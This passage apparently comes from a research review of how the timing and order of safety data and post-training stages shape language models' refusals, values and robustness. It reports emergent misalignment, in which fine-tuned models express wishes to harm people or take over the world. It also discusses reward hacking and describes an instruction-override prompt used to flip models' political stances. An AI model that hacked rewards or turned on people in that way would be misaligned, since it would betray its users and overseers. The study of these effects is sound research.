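The experiment changes the amount of safety data along with its timing. A model that starts on the mix with safety data at the beginning of pretraining trains on it for all 600 billion tokens. Starting 20% of the way through reduces that to 480 billion tokens, and starting 60% of the way through reduces it to 240 billion.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the models with more safety data were not consistently safer, so timing must matter in addition to quantity. I don't think that conclusion follows.

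The same pattern would appear if a moderate amount of safety data worked best regardless of when the model saw it. A cleaner test would train two models on the same 240 billion tokens of the safety mix, one at the beginning of its run and the other at the end.

The error bars don't settle the matter either. The five seeds they cover are five sampled answers from the same model for the attack success rates, and five fits of the classifier for the probes. Sam and colleagues report no repeated pretraining runs, so the bars show how much the results vary for one model, not how much a second model trained with the same recipe would differ. Chang and colleagues saw noticeable differences of this kind in their jailbreak experiments, so a close ranking such as 20% against 60% could easily change on a rerun.

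Confusing timing with amount can also hide an advantage of late data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They inserted the documents throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in the last 1% of training. Before post-training, later insertion changed the models' choices most. After post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the last 1%. But the first model had seen about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Late placement therefore looks very efficient per token, and a two-point gap with one run per condition is weak evidence that early placement is better at all.

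### The last 500 million tokens

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters (49 billion tokens into pretraining). They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on general preference pairs.

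After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. Averaged over three tests, the web-text model refused 89.5% and the safety-text model refused 88.2%, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer the safety-text model based on these tests.

DPO then lowered refusal in both, although it wasn't aimed at refusal. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{post}}$$

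Here $R_{\text{SFT}}$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses after SFT, and $R_{\text{post}}$ is the share it refuses after the next stage. The measure separates how much refusal a model starts with from how much it loses. Overall erosion was 32.2 points for the web-text model and 24.0 for the safety-text model, and their final refusal rates were about 57% and 64%. Lu and colleagues call the 8.2-point difference in erosion "protection".

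The additional 500 million tokens of ordinary web text helped a little, since a copy that went straight to SFT without any extra pretraining lost 37.8 points. The mathematics, the differently filtered web text and the writing about norms gave no consistent protection beyond that of ordinary web text. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety text is unlikely to have worked simply because the model copied such phrases. The results for the synthetic educational text are harder to explain, because it protected refusal on some tests and, after DPO, the model trained on it had an overall refusal rate not significantly different from the safety-text model's.

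To test order directly, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies, each on 500 million tokens of the safety text and 500 million tokens of the differently filtered web text, and varied only the order.

| Test of harmful requests | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

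On average, refusal was 15 points higher when the safety text came last. Since both models were trained on the same text in the same amounts, this is much better evidence of a systematic order effect than the comparison of start times. The test is narrow, though, because it doesn't compare the beginning of pretraining with the end. "First" here means only 500 million tokens before the end, so the result shows that a fairly short stretch of web text can undo the benefit.

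The experiment repeated SFT, DPO and the evaluation with three seeds, but did not repeat training on the 500-million-token window. All the copies share their first 49 billion tokens, so they should vary less than separate pretraining runs, though nobody measured how much less.

The difference between web text and safety text also appeared under RL. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and only 6.1 in the safety-text model. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. A Pythia model showed the same pattern under DPO, with a drop of 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

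The cause of the protection is unclear. DPO moved the weights of both models by about the same amount, so smaller weight changes don't explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals. The effect seems specific to refusal, since tests of flattery and of other values showed no consistent differences.

### How far the late effect extends

The protection shrinks as the final window becomes a smaller part of training. Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints:

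| Tokens seen before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Overall protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The first figure differs from 8.2 because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the true value could well be zero. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint had a similar effect, with a clear signal from 50 million tokens and almost none from 5 million. The window would need about 40 billion tokens to make up 1% of a 4-trillion-token history. Midtraining stages can be that long, but Lu and colleagues collected only 219 million distinct tokens of safety text.

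The protected model also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on ability tests. A classifier that rated how harmful the answers were found at most a weak difference between the two models. Late safety text therefore did more to preserve refusals than to improve the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse. The extra refusals of harmless requests did not appear in Pythia, however.

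Placing safety data late is practical because a developer can try again without repeating all of pretraining. One such method is model spec midtraining (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), in which a model trains on synthetic documents about its intended behaviour before it trains on example conversations. According to *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash, such documents can shape how a model generalises from the later examples. This is another way late pretraining text can matter without visibly affecting behaviour straight away.

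The documents don't always have that effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers inserted the documents from Tice and colleagues between pretraining and reasoning training. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and models trained on documents about badly behaved ones differed on similar multiple-choice questions, but not consistently in realistic conversations or agent tasks. The researchers did not test inserting the documents earlier.

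### Early exposure and later forgetting

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a reason to introduce safety data earlier. They pretrained small models on web text, post-trained them on a target dataset such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, such as chemistry. Models that had also seen some of the music data during pretraining had almost the same loss on music straight after post-training as those that hadn't, but they forgot less of it during the chemistry training.

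In that comparison, models exposed to music data early also saw more of it in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model saw each music document once and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Saving all the music data for post-training gave the best results before the chemistry training, but models that had seen some of the music data in pretraining did better afterward. So the best time to introduce the data depends on whether the developer measures the model before or after someone else fine-tunes it.

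They explain this with a simplified network that has two layers and no nonlinearity. Its important property already appears with two weights, $u$ and $v$, that the network multiplies together. If the product should be 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = v(uv-1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = u(uv-1)$$

If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so the model can never start to learn the feature. If pretraining has already made both weights slightly positive, post-training can increase them until their product is 1.

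In the full model, pretraining learns a feature only if its signal is strong enough. If a feature has strength $\beta$ in the music data, and music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is $\alpha\beta$, so a small share of music can be enough when $\beta$ is large. Post-training can build on this specialised feature, and later chemistry training doesn't change it because chemistry never activates it. Without early exposure to music, post-training has to adapt features that music shares with other subjects, and the chemistry data then overwrites them.

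Real networks rarely have weights at exactly zero, so the theory probably overstates the contrast. The experiments measured loss on music, chemistry and instruction data, not refusals or values. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also advises developers to add specialised data as early as possible, but it examines performance in a specialised field.

A safety experiment gives similar evidence. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to interrupt their own text regularly with a short verdict on whether it was safe. When models learned this only in post-training, fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly erased the habit. It lasted longer in models that had also practised it throughout pretraining. But those models had far more practice in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

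### The same reflections, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of early and late placement over a whole pretraining run. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had another model use it to write short first-person reflections on web documents. They added these reflections to about 10% of the documents. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections throughout all 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another trained on them only in midtraining. Both models learned from the same tokens, except that the midtraining model also processed the annotated documents a second time as context for the reflections, without being trained on them again.

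Minder and colleagues gave the models identical post-training, then presented them with moral dilemmas in which one choice was risky, such as deceiving someone. The model that had seen the reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. It also scored 14 points higher than the midtraining model on hard questions about the constitution. It ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the midtraining model favoured learning and creativity.

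The early model's advantage did not extend to jailbreaks. Both models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained without reflections, and the midtraining model did as well as the early one or slightly better. Timing therefore affected two dispositions differently in the same pair of models.

The early advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage grows with scale, but they tested only two scales, with one run of each kind. They also measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, because models of this size often hedge when they answer freely. The early model gained much less on the dilemmas when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same style as the reflections.

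### Why early and late results can both be right

Early placement worked best for values in dilemmas, for SafeBeam, and for keeping a skill through later fine-tuning. Late placement worked best for protecting refusals from DPO, and it was enough for resisting jailbreaks. The results probably differ partly because these are different dispositions. A refusal can depend on a fairly simple reaction to a harmful request, which recent training may be enough to strengthen. To apply a principle to an unfamiliar dilemma, a model may need to have seen that principle in many contexts. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results of Minder and colleagues.

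"Early" also refers to two different training schedules. In the experiments by Sam, Tice, Minder and their colleagues, the early models were trained on safety data from start to finish. In the order control by Lu and colleagues, the model that got safety text first had none in its last 500 million tokens of training. Starting safety data early could therefore help even if stopping it early does harm.

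Minder and colleagues also trained a third model that saw the reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining. It kept the early model's advantage on values and was more robust to jailbreaks than that model, although it had seen every reflection twice.

None of these experiments compared safety data placed only in the first part of a full pretraining run with the same data placed at the end. That comparison would show whether early data has a lasting effect of its own or helps only because training continues to add more of it. The comparison would need several pretraining runs for each order, and a single run in the experiment by Sam and colleagues took 32 GPUs about a week.

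## Does the order of stages in human-feedback training change a model's values?

Post-training usually starts with SFT and continues with preference optimisation, RL or both. Developers who want to change a model's values need to know which stage sets them and whether that depends on the stages' order.

### SFT sets a model's stances early

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked how models' answers to contested questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", change during post-training. It used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset.

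At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 92% agreement. The model's value on a topic is its average stance. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift between two checkpoints is

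$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the drift is 0.3. Drift measures what a model says about a topic, which could differ from how it acts when given a task.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. Their creators mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular values.

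Both datasets still changed the models' values. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model was close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the general stance of the data, as 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the test topics were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

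The researchers then continued training with DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, an RL algorithm that uses a reward model. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer with UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, as the training data.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
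| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on standard data hardly changes the values that SFT has set. This conclusion fits the small changes they measured but is too strong for the larger ones. For example, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than SFT on Alpaca had.

### Why ordinary preference data moves values so little

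The DPO loss for one pair of answers shows why the later stage often has little effect:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the better and the worse answer. The reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ come from a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of the stage. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

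The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. If both answers support immigration and differ only in length or tone, the model can lower the loss by changing its style without changing its stance. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the two standard datasets they used are like this.

To test the explanation, they used another model to write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the smallest Llama model drifted towards supporting immigration by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration.

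PPO left the stance on immigration almost unchanged in both cases. Its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. So preference optimisation can change values, but whether it does depends on the data, the algorithm and its settings.

Bhatia and colleagues also cite a later blog post that found the same pattern for safety behaviour. But SFT came before preference optimisation in all their own experiments. SFT may set values because it comes first, or because it is better at changing stances than the methods that usually follow it. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that uses the same method at more than one point in training.

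### Five paths through the same opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closer to such an experiment, with five training paths. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers differed. One pair of groups was Democrats and Republicans, and the other pairs differed in education or religion. The researchers wrote 25 variants of each training question and made 11 versions of the training data, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

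They measured the result with an agreement score. If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. After training, the model gives the Democratic answer to 81 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 9 and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 0.9, so it has amplified the imbalance in its data by 0.2.

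All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered in different wording. The effect was weakest for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, and next weakest for SFT followed by GRPO. It was stronger for SFT alone and for the two paths that ended in DPO. On questions that the training data had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. Amplification persisted when the researchers repeated all five paths with two more seeds.

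The paper presents the difference between DPO-then-GRPO and GRPO-then-DPO as evidence that order matters. However, only the last stage in this experiment used the skewed data. Every earlier stage used an even mix, so the model learned the skewed opinions through GRPO on one path and through DPO on the other. The training method used on the skewed data could explain most of the difference, especially since amplification was weak on both paths that ended in GRPO and strong on both that ended in DPO.

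There is better evidence for an effect of history in the two paths that ended in GRPO. Both used the skewed data only in that last stage, but amplification was weaker when a balanced DPO stage had come before it. The researchers suggest that DPO leaves the model very confident, which gives GRPO less to work with. In symbols, GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

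If all the answers in a group are the same, they get the same reward, and the group provides no signal for favoring one answer over another. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question with two options. If it chooses the first option 70% of the time, all eight answers agree in only about 6% of groups. If it chooses that option 99% of the time, they agree in about 92%, and the same GRPO stage would produce far fewer useful groups.

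### Removing a preference

In a second experiment, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a political preference and then tried to remove it. SFT on the 11 mixtures produced starting models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. On the three-stage paths, the second stage used the same mixture as the first. The researchers tried all 11 mixtures in the final stage.

A second round of SFT removed the preference for every starting model. The agreement score crossed 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and DPO removed an extreme preference only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party. GRPO straight after SFT worked about as well as DPO except in the most extreme case. On the paths that included GRPO, no data mixture could restore balance for some starting models. Preferences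 were hardest to remove on the paths with both DPO and GRPO, and models on the one that ended in GRPO kept most of their original preference.

The first stage therefore seems permanent at least partly because of the methods that follow it. A final SFT stage easily overrode it. DPO measures progress from a frozen copy of the model, PPO typically penalises distance from one, and GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model still sometimes gives. All three would tend to preserve whatever came before them, even if it was not the first stage.

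The comparison doesn't show how much order matters by itself. The three-stage paths had more training on the original mixture, which may partly explain why their preferences were harder to change. SFT also had to come first, so the researchers could not test a path that began with DPO or GRPO.

For a developer, the results suggest correcting an unwanted stance with more SFT instead of balanced preference pairs. But SFT also strongly amplified imbalances, so a small skew in the corrective data could give the model a larger preference in the opposite direction.

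### Similar answers, different histories

Two models can give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers change. The researchers tested this by pushing each model towards the party it favoured less. The flip rate is the share of the model's answers matching its preferred party that switched to the other party's answer after the push. The table covers two-stage models that ended up favouring Democratic answers.

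| Preference after the first stage | Prompt says to ignore earlier instructions and switch | Researchers scale down the last weight update | Further fine-tuning on the other party's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had been neutral after the first stage were the easiest to change with a prompt. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers resisted the prompt but often reverted when the researchers weakened the last weight update. The reversion is unsurprising because that update had caused the switch.

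Further fine-tuning is a fairer test of whether the new preference is shallow. On the two-stage paths, it flipped models that had switched parties somewhat more often than models that had favoured Democratic answers throughout. On the three-stage paths, the gap was much larger, at 83% against 28%.

These groups are broad, since the researchers counted any agreement score above 0.6 as Democratic. A model that started neutral may have ended with a weaker preference than one that was Democratic throughout. The table therefore doesn't prove that two models with the same score would differ.

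In a further experiment, the researchers chose models from the five paths with more closely matched agreement scores, differing by at most 0.1. They trained smaller models on each model's answers to 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems. The smaller models picked up the larger models' preferences, although none of the questions were about opinions. The transfer was strongest from models trained with SFT then GRPO, and weakest from those trained with SFT then DPO. So models that agree with a group about equally often can still pass on that preference to different degrees.

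### Helpful first or harmless first

A cleaner test of order uses the same method in both stages and changes only which data comes first. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with preference data for harmlessness and helpfulness. They measured how often the model answered harmful requests harmlessly, and how often a judge model found the model's answer more helpful than another answer.

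Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as training aims. DPO on harmlessness alone raised a Llama 3 model's harmless rate from 46.7% to 90.4%, but lowered its helpfulness win rate from 50.0% to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness alone raised the win rate to 77.2% and lowered the harmless rate to 38.5%.

In successive stages of plain DPO, the effect of the first stage did not last. After training on harmlessness and then helpfulness, the Llama model's harmless rate was 66.5%. In the runs with truthfulness as a third stage, it was 52.7%, only six points above its starting rate. A Mistral model started at 20.2% and scored 51.0% after two stages and 27.1% after three.

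Bhatia and colleagues used different data, which could explain why their finding looks like the opposite of this one. The responses in their standard preference pairs took similar stances, so the later stage gave little signal to change the model's stances. Helpfulness data, by contrast, can reward behaviour that harmlessness training has just discouraged.

*OrthAlign* is a method for reducing this interference. It analyses the weight change from the first stage and finds directions that barely affect what the model has just learned. It then restricts the next stage to those directions. If $g$ is the harmlessness score and $\Delta\theta$ a small weight change, then

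$$g(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

If the change is perpendicular to the gradient of $g$, the last term is zero and harmlessness stays the same to a first approximation. Larger changes can still affect harmlessness through curvature, which this formula leaves out.

Lin and colleagues ran their method in both orders:

| Training order | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
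|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

The paper concludes from the similar averages that the method is robust to order. But order involved a trade-off, because each quality scored higher when it was trained last, harmlessness by 4.6 points and helpfulness by 9.3. A developer who cared mainly about harmful requests would have reason to train harmlessness last, despite the lower average.

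The last stage also had an advantage in the one-weight example with plain SGD. These stages are much too long for the bracket formula to predict the size of the effect. The gap might well be larger with plain DPO, since *OrthAlign* is designed to protect the earlier stage. Lin and colleagues report one figure for each order, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain with a different seed.

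Developers can avoid choosing an order by mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO in sequence with DPO on a mixture. The preference pairs came from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers to each prompt. The harmless rate was above 97% for both methods at every sample size. The helpfulness win rate was 34% to 46% after training in sequence and 53% to 54% after training on the mixture.

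Changing the content of the last stage can also reduce the damage. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness first and safety second. To the safety stage, they added up to 5,000 prompts that each combined an innocent request with a harmful one. The model reached a helpfulness win rate of up to 73% while its harmless rate stayed above 97%. A model trained only on harmful requests can do well by refusing everything, but with the combined prompts it is rewarded for refusing the harmful part and helping with the rest.

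### Why RL may depend more on its path

The suggestion that RL is especially path-dependent, because the model influences its own training data, becomes clearer next to SFT. Leaving out refinements such as GRPO's comparison within groups, the average directions in which the two methods push the weights are

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

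In the SFT expression, the answers $y$ come from a fixed dataset $D$. In RL they come from the model itself, $\pi_\theta$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for each answer. When an early RL update changes the model, it also changes which answers the model can be rewarded for later.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call training on the model's own outputs on-policy and training on answers from elsewhere off-policy. They point out that the model's output also feeds back into its input within a single answer. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a small early change can lead to a very different continuation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the related argument that a post-trained model's behaviour depends heavily on where its training situations come from and how much they depend on the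 model.

SFT can determine whether a later RL stage changes a model's behavior. Suppose that after SFT a model refuses every request that mentions a poison, and a developer then uses RL to reward safe, useful answers about storing pesticides. If the model never produces such an answer, there is nothing to reinforce and it keeps refusing. With the same reward, a model that gives a useful answer one time in ten after SFT could quickly learn to give one nearly every time.

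*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found a similar effect for abilities, using small language models and synthetic multi-step tasks. Some checkpoints could reliably carry out each step separately but never produced a complete solution during RL, and RL could fail to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, RL produced large gains.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that high SFT scores can mislead developers who use them to choose a starting point for RL. According to Qu's summary of earlier research, a checkpoint with a higher SFT score can end up weaker after identical RL. For values, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the SFT model with the best stances or refusal rate without testing how RL changes them. For example, the models that Lu and colleagues trained on web text and safety text had similar refusal rates after SFT,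 but those rates fell by different amounts under GRPO.

### Reversing RL and distillation

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, give unusually clear evidence that the order of training stages changes the result. They combined SFT and RL with on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token. The student learns to make its token probabilities more like the teacher's.

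Their main student model had 4 billion parameters and their teacher model had 14 billion. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test. They used GRPO for RL, with rewards for correct answers.

When RL came before distillation, the student reached 38.5% accuracy after RL, compared with about 42% for the teacher, and distillation from that teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. When distillation came first, the student reached between 38.5% and 43.1% after RL, depending on which distillation checkpoint RL started from.

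The comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the preparatory and final stages used different sets of mathematics problems. Reversing the methods therefore also changed which problems each method used. Still, a stage that improves a model when it comes last can clearly have no benefit when it comes first.

Accuracy fell even though distillation kept bringing the student's word probabilities closer to the teacher's, as intended. The student had learned its own way of solving problems during RL, and distillation seems to have replaced part of it without giving the student the teacher's full ability.

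By contrast, a short SFT stage on correct solutions written by the teacher raised the student's best accuracy during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and removed the decline that otherwise followed the peak. Most of the benefit came within the first 75 to 150 steps.

Acikgoz and colleagues also compared SFT and distillation as preparation for RL. Students prepared by SFT began RL with slightly higher accuracy on average. After 260 steps, however, every student prepared by distillation had reached at least 38.5%, while none prepared by SFT had passed 36.8%.

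Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares a student better for RL because it gives feedback on the student's own answers, which RL also starts from. They did not test this directly. Distillation may also preserve more of the variety in answers that RL needs, but this does not seem to be a sufficient explanation, since some SFT students began with more varied word predictions than the distilled ones and still finished lower.

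These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that reversing the same stages would change a model's values. They do show that a model's current score can poorly predict how the next stage will change it. The flip rates and distillation results suggest the same for political preferences.

### Where chance enters RL

Self-generated data could also increase run-to-run variation. A simple comparison is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final share of red balls rises from one half to two thirds.

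Red and blue could stand for two equally good ways of declining a request, one blunt and one friendly. If the model happens to give blunt refusals more often early on, RL reinforces them and makes them more common. Two runs with the same reward could therefore develop different refusal styles. SFT on a fixed dataset with equal numbers of each would instead push every run back towards an even split.

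The urn exaggerates the drift GRPO would produce. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO does not favour any of them, so the probabilities of two equally good answers can drift apart only while worse answers still appear alongside them. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit the drift further.

The reward can also vary by chance, because the reward model's random seed affects which answers it scores highly. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards during alignment. RL leads the language model to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's particular errors matter more on these answers.

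Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds reduced reward hacking more than combining models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Some reward hacking remained because the reward models shared some errors that the language model could exploit. A developer who repeats only the RL stage with new seeds, and keeps the same reward model, will miss the variation that comes from the reward model.

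We still lack good measurements of how much models' values differ between RL runs. The repeated runs in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* show that amplification does not depend on one particular seed, but they used only three seeds and a narrow set of survey questions. Post-training in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments was almost perfectly repeatable with the same seed, but it consisted of SFT and DPO on fixed data. In RL, small differences between runs can change the training data itself, so RL may be less repeatable.

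## Does emergent misalignment depend on the seed or the schedule?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when answering questions unrelated to programming, but a copy trained on secure code did not.

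The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on insecure code doesn't specify how a model should answer a question about marriage. In the BERT experiments, seeds made the most difference to behaviour that the training data underspecified in this way, so emergent misalignment might also vary a lot between runs.

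### Twelve models, two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, using two seeds for every model but one. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table gives the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code, so a positive number means that insecure code led to lower alignment scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

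| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |

Only the first two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein call the next three inconsistent, but a result can be significant for one seed and not the other even if the seeds don't really differ. Llama-3.1-70B missed the usual cutoff of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.051. Based on a rough calculation from the published p-values, the seeds differ by less than two standard errors for each of the three inconsistent models, and chance in the sampled completions could explain a gap of that size.

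The gap between seeds is clearer for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at about 2.8 standard errors, although the study classifies this model as unaffected. Training on insecure code seemed to make it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. Among eleven models, one gap of this size is only modest evidence of a seed effect. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much the results would vary across many runs.

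Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and damage, but the correlation depends on a few models with about 200 billion parameters or more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link with size among eight models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the study could not have detected a change that happens only above that size.

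The figure of 2 in 12 describes small models trained on insecure code, not emergent misalignment in general. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) got misaligned answers about 45% of the time from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad career advice.

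### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from each run of about 40 steps to find the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. By that checkpoint, the model had on average made 93% of its progress in learning to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, a developer could have stopped training at that checkpoint and kept at least 90% of the progress.

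The right moment to stop training can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed, after 97% of the progress, and at step 12 with the other, after 75%. A developer who reused a safe stopping point from one run in the next could easily train for too long.

The seed also seemed to affect what some models learned first. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B began to lose accuracy on a test of truthfulness before it had made any measurable progress on the coding task. With the other, it had made 93% of its progress on the task before its truthfulness fell. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the figures were 6% and 100%. Both models ended up less truthful with both seeds. In terms of the 2022 post's two questions, the outcome of one run was a fairly good predictor of another's, but the runs looked quite different partway through. The percentages are uncertain because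 they depend on when a noisy difference became significant.

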